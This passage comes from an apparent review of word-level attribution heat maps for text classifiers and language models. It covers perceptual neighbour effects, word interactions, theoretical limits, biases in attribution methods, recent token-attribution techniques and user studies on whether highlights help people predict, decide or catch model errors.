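Contrast may have a simpler cause in colour vision. Mittelstädt, Stoffel and Keim (2014), in *Methods for Compensating Contrast Effects in Information Visualization*, describe how a coloured point looks brighter when the area around it is darker, so people misread the value it represents. People cannot accurately compensate for this illusion even when they know about it. When the researchers adjusted the colours to cancel it, participants compared and estimated values twice as accurately. If colour vision is the cause, a pale "York" beside a dark "since" would look paler than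 it is, regardless of how the reader groups words into phrases. However, colour vision cannot explain assimilation, and it does not easily explain the differences between left and right neighbours. Jacovi and colleagues think reading direction probably contributes to those differences, since English readers see the left neighbour before the rated word.

### Do these results count against word-level explanations?

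In their abstract, Jacovi and colleagues write that the results "question whether" explanations of text should stay at word level, without recommending that designers abandon it. They describe the study as a "proof of existence" that, in one plausible setting, context outside a word can influence how lay readers interpret its score. They advise designers in other settings either to test for the effect or to assume, as a precaution, that it may occur.

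The evidence for a *phrase* effect is weaker than the evidence for some neighbour effect. Each experiment tested four types of neighbour, which makes it more likely that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 by chance. A simple correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. With random scores, only the effect of contrast with a left neighbour outside a chunk passes (*p* = 0.002), and that effect does not involve a phrase. With SHAP scores, the effect of right neighbours in a chunk just passes (*p* = 0.01).

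The choice of phrase measure matters too. Jacovi and colleagues repeated the analysis of the random scores with other thresholds and other measures of co-occurrence, and found similar general patterns. But the *p*-value for left neighbours in a chunk rose from 0.038 to 0.082 with a measure based on mutual information, and fell to 0.015 with φ² and a much lower threshold. They chose φ² and the 87.5% threshold after comparing the options on their data, partly because no other combination explained the ratings better. That is a sensible way to define a phrase, but it makes a result near the significance threshold less convincing.

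More direct evidence that phrases matter comes from comparing the estimates for chunks with those for other pairs. In both experiments, the two differed significantly for some combinations of colours. This is a better test than noting that one effect is significant and another is not. But it involves many separate comparisons across the range of colours, and chunks again made a difference on the left in the first experiment and on the right in the second.

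If readers do merge the colours within a phrase, there is a fair argument for giving the phrase a single score. Readers who see a dark "New" and a pale "York" would already be combining the two in their own way, which the designer can't control. One colour across "New York", including the space between the words, would make the combination explicit and the same for every reader. It would also have prevented the participant's confusion over "care of it".

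Jacovi and colleagues did not test a phrase-level display, so their study doesn't show whether colouring whole phrases would help readers judge importance more accurately. It would remove the pull between words inside a phrase, but "New York" would still stand next to an unrelated word such as "since". With random scores, contrast between unrelated neighbours is the more dependable effect. If colour vision causes this contrast, it could affect coloured phrases too.

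Colouring whole phrases might remove a small and uncertain distortion but enlarge a well-established one, the effect of length on ratings. Word length affected ratings in all five experiments, three in 2022 and two here, probably because longer words have larger coloured patches, and phrases differ in length more than words do.

Other remedies keep the word as the unit. Bar charts are one, but the 2022 analysis of them did not include terms for neighbouring words, so it is unknown whether they prevent assimilation or contrast. Another is to print each score as a number over its colour. *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations* (2020) compared five ways of showing tables of values in three experiments and found that printing digits over a heat map increased accuracy by 10 to 60 percent. The tasks were to locate values, find extremes and identify clusters, so the result may not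 apply to running text, where numbers could interfere with reading.

### What would settle the question?

No replication of the neighbour effect seems to have appeared by late 2026, in English or any other language, and nobody seems to have tested it with developers or domain experts. The academic database Scopus lists only four citations of the paper by Jacovi and colleagues. Researchers have compared words with longer units in other ways. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) measures, among other things, how well explanations built from tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans agree with the parts of a text that people marked as important. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes that comparison. Agreement with people's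 markings concerns which parts an explanation selects, and doesn't show whether readers interpret the colours correctly.

Other languages could help separate the possible causes. If reading direction explains the differences between left and right, they should reverse in Hebrew or Arabic. German writes many phrases as one word, such as "Eishockey" for "ice hockey", so even a word-level display gives them a single colour. A first check would need no new participants, because Schuff and colleagues released their 2022 data. They needed the score of every word in a sentence to calculate saliency rank, so it should be possible to add neighbour terms to the analysis of the English and German ratings. However, the reviews were short and may contain few chunks.

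Experts might merge the colours of neighbouring words either less or more than lay readers do. A developer who knows that the software scores each token separately has a reason to read the words one by one, as the "care of it" participant did after noticing the white gaps. A doctor who reads "shortness of breath" as a single symptom may merge its colours more readily than a layperson would.

The missing experiment would show three groups of readers the same texts and the same model. One group would see an ordinary word-level heat map, the second would see one colour per phrase, and the third would see the word-level heat map with the scores printed on it. The third group is necessary because phrase colouring might help only by making the display easier to read, and printed scores might do that too. The model should be simple enough for its true scores to be known, like the additive classifier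 in Schuff's follow-up study, so that readers' answers can be checked against them.

The researchers should also control the colour of neighbouring words. Each sentence would have two versions, shown to different readers. For example, "York" would have the same shade in both, but "New" would be pale in one and dark in the other. The difference in ratings would then measure the neighbour's effect without a complicated statistical model. In the phrase-level group, each phrase would keep its colour while the phrase next to it changed colour. The researchers should publish their definition of a phrase and their main comparison before collecting data.

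A neutral question for readers would be how the model's output would change if a given passage were missing. Asking "How important was 'York'?" would put the phrase-level display at a disadvantage because it gives "York" no score of its own. Asking "How important was 'New York'?" would put the word-level display at a disadvantage because readers would have to add up the scores themselves. If readers of phrases answered the neutral question more accurately than both other groups, that would be direct evidence against showing scores at word level. If readers with printed numbers did as well as readers of phrases, the problem would lie in the colours and could be fixed without changing the unit.

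## Can one score per word describe what a model did with a text?

A list of word scores leaves out how the words combined to affect the output. Two models with different rules can therefore have identical heat maps, and even a reader who interpreted every colour perfectly could not use them to tell the models apart. The omission matters a great deal when the output depends on a combination of words, but little when a single word determines it.

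### Two models with one heat map

Two small, illustrative sentiment models each take the text "not good" as input. A positive output means the text is favourable, and a negative output means it is unfavourable.

| Words present | Output of model A | Output of model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| good | +1 | 0 |
| not good | −1 | −1 |

Model A treats "good" as favourable and "not" as reversing it. Model B treats any text containing "not" as unfavourable, whether or not it also contains "good".

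Two words can be added in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two contributions:

| Model and word | Contribution if added first | Contribution if added second | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, "not" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |
| A, "good" | 1 − 0 = +1 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 |
| B, "not" | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 |
| B, "good" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 0 |

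Both heat maps show a strongly coloured "not" and an uncoloured "good", which fairly describes model B. In model A, "good" scores zero only because its two contributions cancel. A developer who concluded that "good" was irrelevant to model A would be wrong, because deleting the word raises the output from −1 to 0. Deleting "not" would raise the output to +1 in model A but only to 0 in model B.

The missing quantity is the *interaction* between the two words. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) defines it as the effect of adding both words minus the effects of adding each one alone:

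$$\Delta_{ij} = [f(\{i,j\}) - f(\varnothing)] - [f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing)] - [f(\{j\}) - f(\varnothing)]$$

For model A this gives −1 − 0 − 1 = −2, and for model B it gives −1 − (−1) − 0 = 0. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two words. In model A, "not" gets its own effect of 0 plus half of −2, and "good" gets its own effect of +1 plus the other half. With the interaction and the two scores, a reader could undo the split and recover all four outputs. The scores alone are too few to recover them, and the shortfall grows quickly with the length of the text, because each extra word adds one score but doubles the number of shortened versions.

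Deletion scores would distinguish these two models, since they are −2 and −1 in model A and −1 and 0 in model B. But deletion removes one word at a time, so in a longer text it doesn't show what happens when two words are removed together. Giving "not good" a single colour would avoid the false impression that "good" did nothing in model A, but the phrase would score −1 in both models, so the display still wouldn't distinguish the two rules.

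### Combinations in real models

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each were favourable on its own, but the model's output depends on the double negative. When the researchers masked "never" and left "fails" in place, the output changed from positive to negative.

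Their method, SPEX, looks for such combinations directly. Like LIME, it runs the model on many versions of the text with words masked and fits a function to the outputs, but its function has terms for groups of words as well as single words. Testing every group is impractical, since a text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups matter, and it chooses its masks with an error-correcting code from communications engineering, which makes those groups easy to identify. It can handle inputs of about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

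Kang and colleagues then tested how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random parts of the text are masked. Explanations with interactions did up to about 20% better than separate scores. A successor method by much the same team, described in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needs about a tenth as many runs of the model. In that paper's tests, extra runs soon stopped improving the separate scores but kept improving the explanations with interactions.

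Shapley values did especially badly at this kind of prediction, worse than always guessing the average output. This is a weaker criticism than it may seem, because a Shapley value is designed to divide up the output for one text, not to predict the outputs for thousands of randomly masked versions. But it does mean that people shouldn't use the scores to work out what the model would do with a heavily edited text.

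Other results from Butler and colleagues support scoring words individually. When a group of words had a large joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually had large effects too. For the most important groups in their sentiment and image-captioning examples, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one member were also among the most important. So a word-level heat map will often mark the right words, even though it cannot show how they combine. Model A is an exception because the effect of "good" cancels exactly.

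The researchers also needed about 200 terms to match the faithfulness of their full explanation. No readable heat map could show 200 overlapping groups of words, so a more complete explanation would need another kind of display or would have to leave out most of the groups.

### What mathematical proofs rule out

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that use attention to combine information from different tokens. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that, except in trivial cases, a transformer cannot behave exactly like a sum of word scores.

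The proof relies on a text that repeats one word. Attention takes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The average of five identical items equals any one of them, so "perfect perfect perfect perfect perfect" produces the same output as "perfect". If the output were a sum of word scores, each repetition would push it further. The proof leaves out the information about word order that real transformers receive. However, the researchers also trained ordinary transformers on artificial data that followed an additive rule, and the models' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated.

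Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores. Its *value* is the output it would produce alone, and its *importance* determines how much weight it gets beside other tokens:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Here *v* is the value, *s* the importance, and *α* the resulting share of the total weight. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When up to ten random tokens were removed, the two-score explanation predicted the model's outputs with as much as 70% less error than the closest competitor. But SHAP did equally well in a deletion test that depends only on how the words are ranked. One score per word may therefore be enough to rank the words, even when it isn't enough to predict the output.

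Two scores per word cannot describe every combination either. The formula is a weighted average, so the output for "not good" would have to lie between the outputs for "not" and "good" alone. In model A, "not" alone gives 0 and "good" alone gives +1, but "not good" gives −1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any reasonably flexible type of model, some attribution scores may be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in one input. The result covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline and which treat each input part independently when the model does so too. These scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the example, near the baseline, so two models can respond to a small change in opposite ways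 and still get the same score.

A zero score therefore does not imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that drew this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival. It would be the same mistake to conclude from a zero score that the word "good" has no effect in model A.

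In experiments with neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at finding which way to change an input and which inputs the model was sensitive to. However, the data were tables and images, and the proof assumes inputs that can take many values. An input that records only whether a word is present has two. The theorem is therefore more relevant to replacing a word, which allows thousands of alternatives, than to deleting it.

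Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider all the models that would produce the output a user sees for one example. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, which takes more than ruling out a model or two. They prove that SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are likewise uninformative about smooth functions in general, but informative about functions that change slowly and have little curvature.

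These proofs concern tables of data, but the toy example shows the principle. A user who sees only the output −1 and the scores −1 and 0 cannot tell whether the model is A or B. If the user also knew that the words did not interact and that an empty text gives 0, the same output and scores would fit only model B.

These limits also apply to scores for phrases and sentences. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of inputs, and a list of separate phrase or sentence scores represents interactions between its units no better than a list of word scores does.

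### Scores that reflect the method

Interactions are a problem even for a perfectly calculated score. A score can also reflect the biases of the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested for this with three artificial datasets of 20-token texts. One mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and the third shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. The researchers assigned each text one of two labels at random, so there was nothing to learn and no word should have mattered.

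They trained two transformers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each from different random starting points. Six attribution methods then picked the highest-scoring token in each test text. Without bias, those top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions, and no type of token should come up more often than its frequency warrants. The researchers measured the departure from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The figures for position in the texts of full stops and commas were:

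| Attribution method | BERT | ModernBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Partition SHAP (a variant of SHAP) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients had less position bias, but in ModernBERT it favoured full stops over commas. On average across the methods, ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same amount on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

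The same distance also measures how much the methods differ from each other. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in its choice of positions was also the furthest from an even spread. The same was true for types of token in four of the six. A developer who runs several methods therefore has some reason to distrust the one that differs most from the rest. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they are unbiased, since they can share a bias. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test faithfulness, were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal that the plain gradient was the most biased.

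Models that have learned nothing are an extreme case. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on real sentences to detect statements about causes, and the models did so almost perfectly. Each text joined three sentences, which the researchers tested in all six orders. The highest-scoring word now tended to fall in the same sentence wherever that sentence was placed, although the scores for BERT leaned slightly towards the end of the text. With BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce", "increases" and "weaken". With ModernBERT, integrated gradients also picked punctuation, articles and topic words such as "climate". A strong signal in the text evidently reduces the effect of a method's biases but doesn't remove it.

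### When a single word is the right unit

The causal verbs task suits word scores because one word often settles the label. Word scores are also suited to finding many faults, for the same reason. A model may rely on a trigger word that an attacker planted in its training data, a person's name, a number, or a *spurious marker*, which is a feature that happens to go with a label but has nothing to do with it. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a watermark on X-ray images that a model might use to predict disease. The equivalent in a medical note could be the name of the hospital.

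Scoring phrases instead of words can hide a classifier's fault. In "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi.", the classifier gave "bland" a score of −0.38 and "gnocchi" −0.07. A faulty classifier that reacted to any mention of gnocchi might give the same two scores in reverse. A display that added the scores for "bland gnocchi" would show −0.45 for both classifiers. Only the word-level display would show that the faulty one had reacted to the dish.

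This is the reverse of the "not good" problem. One score for a group of words can hide a bad reason next to a good one, while separate scores miss the words' joint effect. Which limitation matters more depends on what the user is looking for. A user who suspects a single bad cue needs word scores, but one who wants to know how the model handled negation needs to see how the words combined, which neither word scores nor a phrase score shows.

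### Recent methods for large language models

Researchers have continued to develop token-level methods for models that generate text. Each token in a generated answer can have its own explanation, so these methods usually score the input tokens separately for each output token.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *TokenShapley* to help users check particular details in an answer, such as names, years and numbers. A sentence recommending a medicine may mention its effect on migraines and its risk to the liver, and a single source cited for the whole sentence could support only one of these points. For every token in the source documents, TokenShapley stores a numerical representation of the words before it. It then represents the words before the answer token in the same way and searches for the closest matches. Each match counts as a vote for the token that followed it in the source,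 and a Shapley value measures how much each source token contributes to the vote for the answer token.

The table compares TokenShapley with two alternatives. One matches the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the source. The other, ContextCite, removes whole sentences and fits a linear model to the results. All figures are for the language model Mistral-7B, except those for Natural Questions.

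| Test | TokenShapley | Matching of representations | ContextCite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct passage for a key word, QuoteSum | 92.2% | 80.7% | not tested |
| Correct passage for a key word, Verifiability-Granular | 84.8% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Correct sentences for an answer, Natural Questions (F1) | 0.417 | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| Drop in the answer's log-probability after removal of the chosen sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | 1.33 | 0.30 | 1.48 |

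TokenShapley's lead on the first two tests depends partly on who ran the rival method. That method's developers had reported 90.0% and 77.7% with the same language model, which would cut the lead to about 2 and 7 percentage points. Only the last row tests what the model relied on, and there the sentence-level method did better, although it directly optimises that measure. TokenShapley explains the vote among stored matches, which stands in for the language model, so it is better suited to finding support for a fact than to finding faults in a model. The fine detail is also mainly in the answer, because all four tests counted whole passages or sentences of the source.

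Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, work with the language model itself. The Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each number in the model's final internal state responds to each number in a token's embedding. Computing the whole table would be slow, so the researchers calculate only the response in one chosen direction, which takes a single backward pass through the model. There are three choices of direction:

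- Semantic Scope scores tokens by their influence on one particular next word.
- Fisher Scope uses their influence on the probabilities of all possible next words.
- Temperature Scope uses their influence on how confident the prediction is.

In one example, where a small LLaMA model was about to describe a person's politics, Semantic Scope traced "liberal" to the token "Columbia" and "conservative" to the pair "the South". In a translation of Dante, Fisher Scope traced "world" to the single Italian word "mondo", but traced part of a harder line to several source words. The scores are lengths, which cannot be negative, so they show influence but not its direction.

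Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models, using English passages and German-to-English translations. They blanked out the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons, but often by small margins. For the smallest LLaMA model on the English passages, the fall was 1.32 with the best Scope, 1.28 with an older gradient method and 0.26 with random choice. Integrated gradients did better in one comparison, on translation with a Gemma model. The researchers also warn that position can still bias the scores, because transformers tend to attend to tokens at the start of the input whatever they mean, which can give those tokens high scores.

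Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, or HETA, is more elaborate. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

*M* estimates how much information can flow from token *i* to the predicted token through the attention layers. *S* measures curvature (how the gradient changes near the token), which can reveal an influence where the gradient is close to zero. *I* is the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked. The researchers gave *S* and *I* equal weight.

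On a softened version of the comprehensiveness test with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on one dataset, and none of the nine rival methods scored above 2.05. That is a large lead, but both the test and HETA measure how the output changes when tokens are obscured.

In another test, the researchers placed a passage from a story before a science passage that answered a question, and checked whether the science passage received higher scores. Two language models, not people, marked the relevant words. The published definition of the measure is the science passage's share of the total score minus the story's share, so it cannot exceed 1. HETA's reported results are between 4.25 and 5.10, so either the definition or the scale must be wrong, and the size of HETA's lead means little until someone clarifies which. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, especially for long texts.

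All three methods still give each input token a single score per prediction. HETA's curvature term responds to interactions between tokens, but the final score does not show whether a token influenced the prediction alone or in combination with another token.

### Who uses word scores, and for what?

Developers can make the best use of such scores, because they can rerun the model on altered texts. If "gnocchi" has a suspiciously high score, a developer can run the model on "bland risotto" instead. The heat map only has to narrow down the words worth testing, and a wrong suggestion leads to only a few extra runs.

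The same approach deals with the "not good" problem on a small scale. A developer who suspects two words can measure their interaction directly by running the model four times: with both words, with each alone and with neither. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing generally, once the developer has decided exactly what question to ask. For larger combinations, a tool such as SPEX can search for the words that interact, and Kang and colleagues used it to trace a reasoning error in GPT-4o mini. Günther and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that explanations of single outputs have proved hard to use even for debugging.

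People who check a model's answers against documents need to find the passages that support them. An editor confirming a date needs the passage that states it, and cares less whether the model used that passage.

Auditors and people affected by a decision often cannot rerun the model, so they have to take the scores as they are, and the mathematical limits apply in full. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that explanations of this type, in their present form, would satisfy that right. They suggest that developers should at least add a guarantee, such as that the model is simple or that the explanation also holds for similar inputs. For a rejected applicant, the guarantee might be that changing any other word in the application would have made little difference.

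## Do highlighted words help people understand or check a model?

In most experiments, people who saw word highlights did no better at their task than people who saw none. They sometimes worked faster or accepted more of the model's mistakes. The results are easier to interpret if we separate three things that highlights might help people do.

Someone who understands the classifier that labelled "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi." negative should be able to *predict* its output for a new review. Someone who uses its labels to help sort reviews should *decide* correctly more often, and someone who supervises it should *notice its errors*, such as a glowing review that it labels negative because of the word "gnocchi".

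An explanation can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. If a classifier is right 84% of the time, a person who always copies its label is also right 84% of the time but never catches an error. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will therefore raise their accuracy whenever the model is better at the task than they are. So researchers also count how often people accept incorrect advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls *over-reliance*, and how often they reject correct advice, which it calls *under-reliance*.

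A study that finds no benefit from highlighted words has not shown that they do harm. A small experiment can easily miss a real benefit, so its margin of error matters as much as its average result.

### Predicting the model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For the film reviews, one type of explanation listed five words with their LIME weights.

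In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new texts. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new texts again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered texts, first without and then with explanations of the originals. The model was right on exactly half of the texts, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct label.

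Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs for film reviews. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points (*p* = .834), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to +11. This is not evidence of a benefit, but the experiment was too small to rule out either a useful benefit or a similarly large harm. With the table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points (*p* = .014), so it can help when the inputs are a few fixed categories.

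One example suggests why text is harder. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and LIME gave five of its words weights below 0.04. The altered version replaced three of those words, one of them with "devoid", and the model's output changed to negative. The small weights gave students no reason to expect this, because weights for the original words contained no information about what a new word would do.

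Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues reduced this problem in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) by giving participants one test review after every two training reviews. They recruited 173 people through Mechanical Turk and used models that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do this only slightly better than chance, so participants had few firm ideas about which words should matter.

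For each review, participants first guessed the model's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its label, without changing the hotel experience the guest described. During training, they saw highlights that updated as they typed. During the test, they saw the model's output but no highlights. The table shows the results for BERT. The "linear copy" is a simple model with one fixed weight per word, trained to imitate BERT. It agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews.

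| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly | Labels changed by editing, training | Labels changed by editing, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

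None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, and LIME did not help with editing either. Integrated gradients helped people edit while they could see the highlights, but the advantage disappeared in the test, when the explanations were gone. Only the linear copy's weights combined with the cue words had a clear effect in the test. The weights alone gave an advantage that fell just short of significance.

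Participants did pay attention to LIME, making 67% of their first substitutions in the fifth of words it scored highest, compared with about 20% expected by chance. But editing those words lowered the model's confidence less than editing the words picked out by integrated gradients or the linear copy, so LIME's scores seem to have been a bigger problem here than how participants used them.

The list of cue words worked because it described how the model behaved across many reviews, while a heat map covers one review at a time. The list still consisted of single words, so this experiment is not evidence against explaining models with single words. Hotel reviews may be a favourable case for such explanations, though, since a model that simply adds up word weights imitated BERT well on them.

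### Deciding with the model's help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied decisions that 1,626 people made with an AI's help on three tasks. Two tasks used highlights and asked participants to judge whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative. The third used law-school admission questions with written arguments. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

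One group worked without the AI, another saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw LIME highlights. Each group had about 100 people. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the words supporting the recommendation were also highlighted. The AI's advice helped, but the highlights added no detectable benefit (*p* = .24), and the result for book reviews was similar (*p* = .22). Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases one of the researchers picked by hand also made no significant difference, so poor attribution scores do not fully explain the result.

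The average combines opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights for the recommended label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so they learned to rely on it less. Each set of reviews had only eight wrong recommendations, so the choice of reviews could also explain much of this difference.

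Earlier experiments seemed more encouraging, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in them was far more accurate than the people. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Participants could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

A later reanalysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), supports this interpretation. It found that LIME heat maps improved decisions in Lai and Tan's task, but so did heat maps that coloured words at random. Random colours contain no information about a review, so at least part of the improvement probably came from something other than the explanation's content. The reanalysis also found that most highlights in the beer and book reviews added almost no useful information to what people could already work out. People can tell without a highlight,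 for example, that "bland" is a complaint. The researchers could have predicted before the study began that these highlights would fail.

### Highlights and written reasons in one experiment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared highlights with written reasoning. Their 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific) judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for example, and is not just "good job".

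Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: without AI, with the AI's label, and with the label plus highlights, written reasons or both. The AI was right 80% of the time. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for tutors and the second for the Prolific group.

| Condition | Correct judgements | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Seconds per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
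| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Label and reasons | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance (*F*(1,94) = 8.81, *p* = .004) and reduced under-reliance (*p* = .004). Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance (*F*(1,94) = 0.49, *p* = .482) or under-reliance (*p* = .134). Neither significantly changed overall accuracy, but both slowed people down, and highlights nearly doubled the time per response compared with the label alone.

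Chen and colleagues produced the highlights by prompting GPT-4 to mark effective praise in a response, not by using an attribution method. Nobody knows whether the marked parts determined GPT-4's label. The experiment therefore shows how people react to highlighted text beside a recommendation, but not whether accurate attribution scores would change how much they rely on the model.

Even for highlights of this kind, the result is weak evidence of safety. The AI gave only four wrong labels in each condition, and in three of the four it rejected effective praise. GPT-4 may have highlighted little in those responses, so the highlights had little chance to mislead people. Participants also misjudged about half of these responses without any AI. Part of what the researchers count as over-reliance therefore comes from the difficulty of the responses.

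### Noticing the model's errors

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick deliberately used a model that made many mistakes. Participants read comments by Wikipedia editors and estimated what share of people would call each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or over three quarters. The researchers determined the correct answers by asking 54 other people about each comment, and the model's answers were correct 37.5% of the time.

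The highlights in this experiment were unusually faithful to how the model worked. One part of the model selected words from the comment, and a second part made the prediction from those words alone. Readers could therefore see exactly which words the second part used, but not why the first part chose them.

People still did not notice more errors with highlights. When they could see the model's prediction, they were right 52.5% of the time without highlights and 52.4% with them, and they agreed with the model almost equally often. Carton and colleagues had 80 people in each condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, so their result is better evidence against a large benefit than the one with LIME and film reviews. Highlights did reduce the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds (*p* = .032).

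When people saw highlights without the prediction, their rate of missed toxic comments rose from 27.6% to 35.3% (*p* = .004), although they also raised fewer false alarms. The model tends to leave comments unmarked when it classifies them as harmless, so readers may have assumed that any comment without highlights was harmless.

The clearest harm appeared in a test of highlights that a language model writes into its own answer. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts where its answer uses them. Here again, the model chooses the highlighted text itself, without an attribution method. Sixty-three students had two minutes to check each answer to a set of arithmetic and reading questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

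| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made checking faster and made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is a net benefit because models are usually right. Highlights raised people's accuracy by 5.7 points when the model was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when the model was wrong, so by these figures they improve overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

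But the overall figure can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If people behave as they did in the experiment, with highlights they will miss about 23 of the wrong answers instead of 14, but wrongly reject about 147 right answers instead of 201. That might be acceptable for a student checking homework, but not for someone checking drug doses.

Results from fact-checking research are similarly mixed. Sun reports that in earlier studies attribution had little effect on how well people judged claims, but could lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice.

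### Moderators, translators, journalists and doctors

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special expertise. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and 20 of them used novices. Those experiments tested many kinds of help besides highlights. Experts might benefit more because they know what to look for, or less because they need less help.

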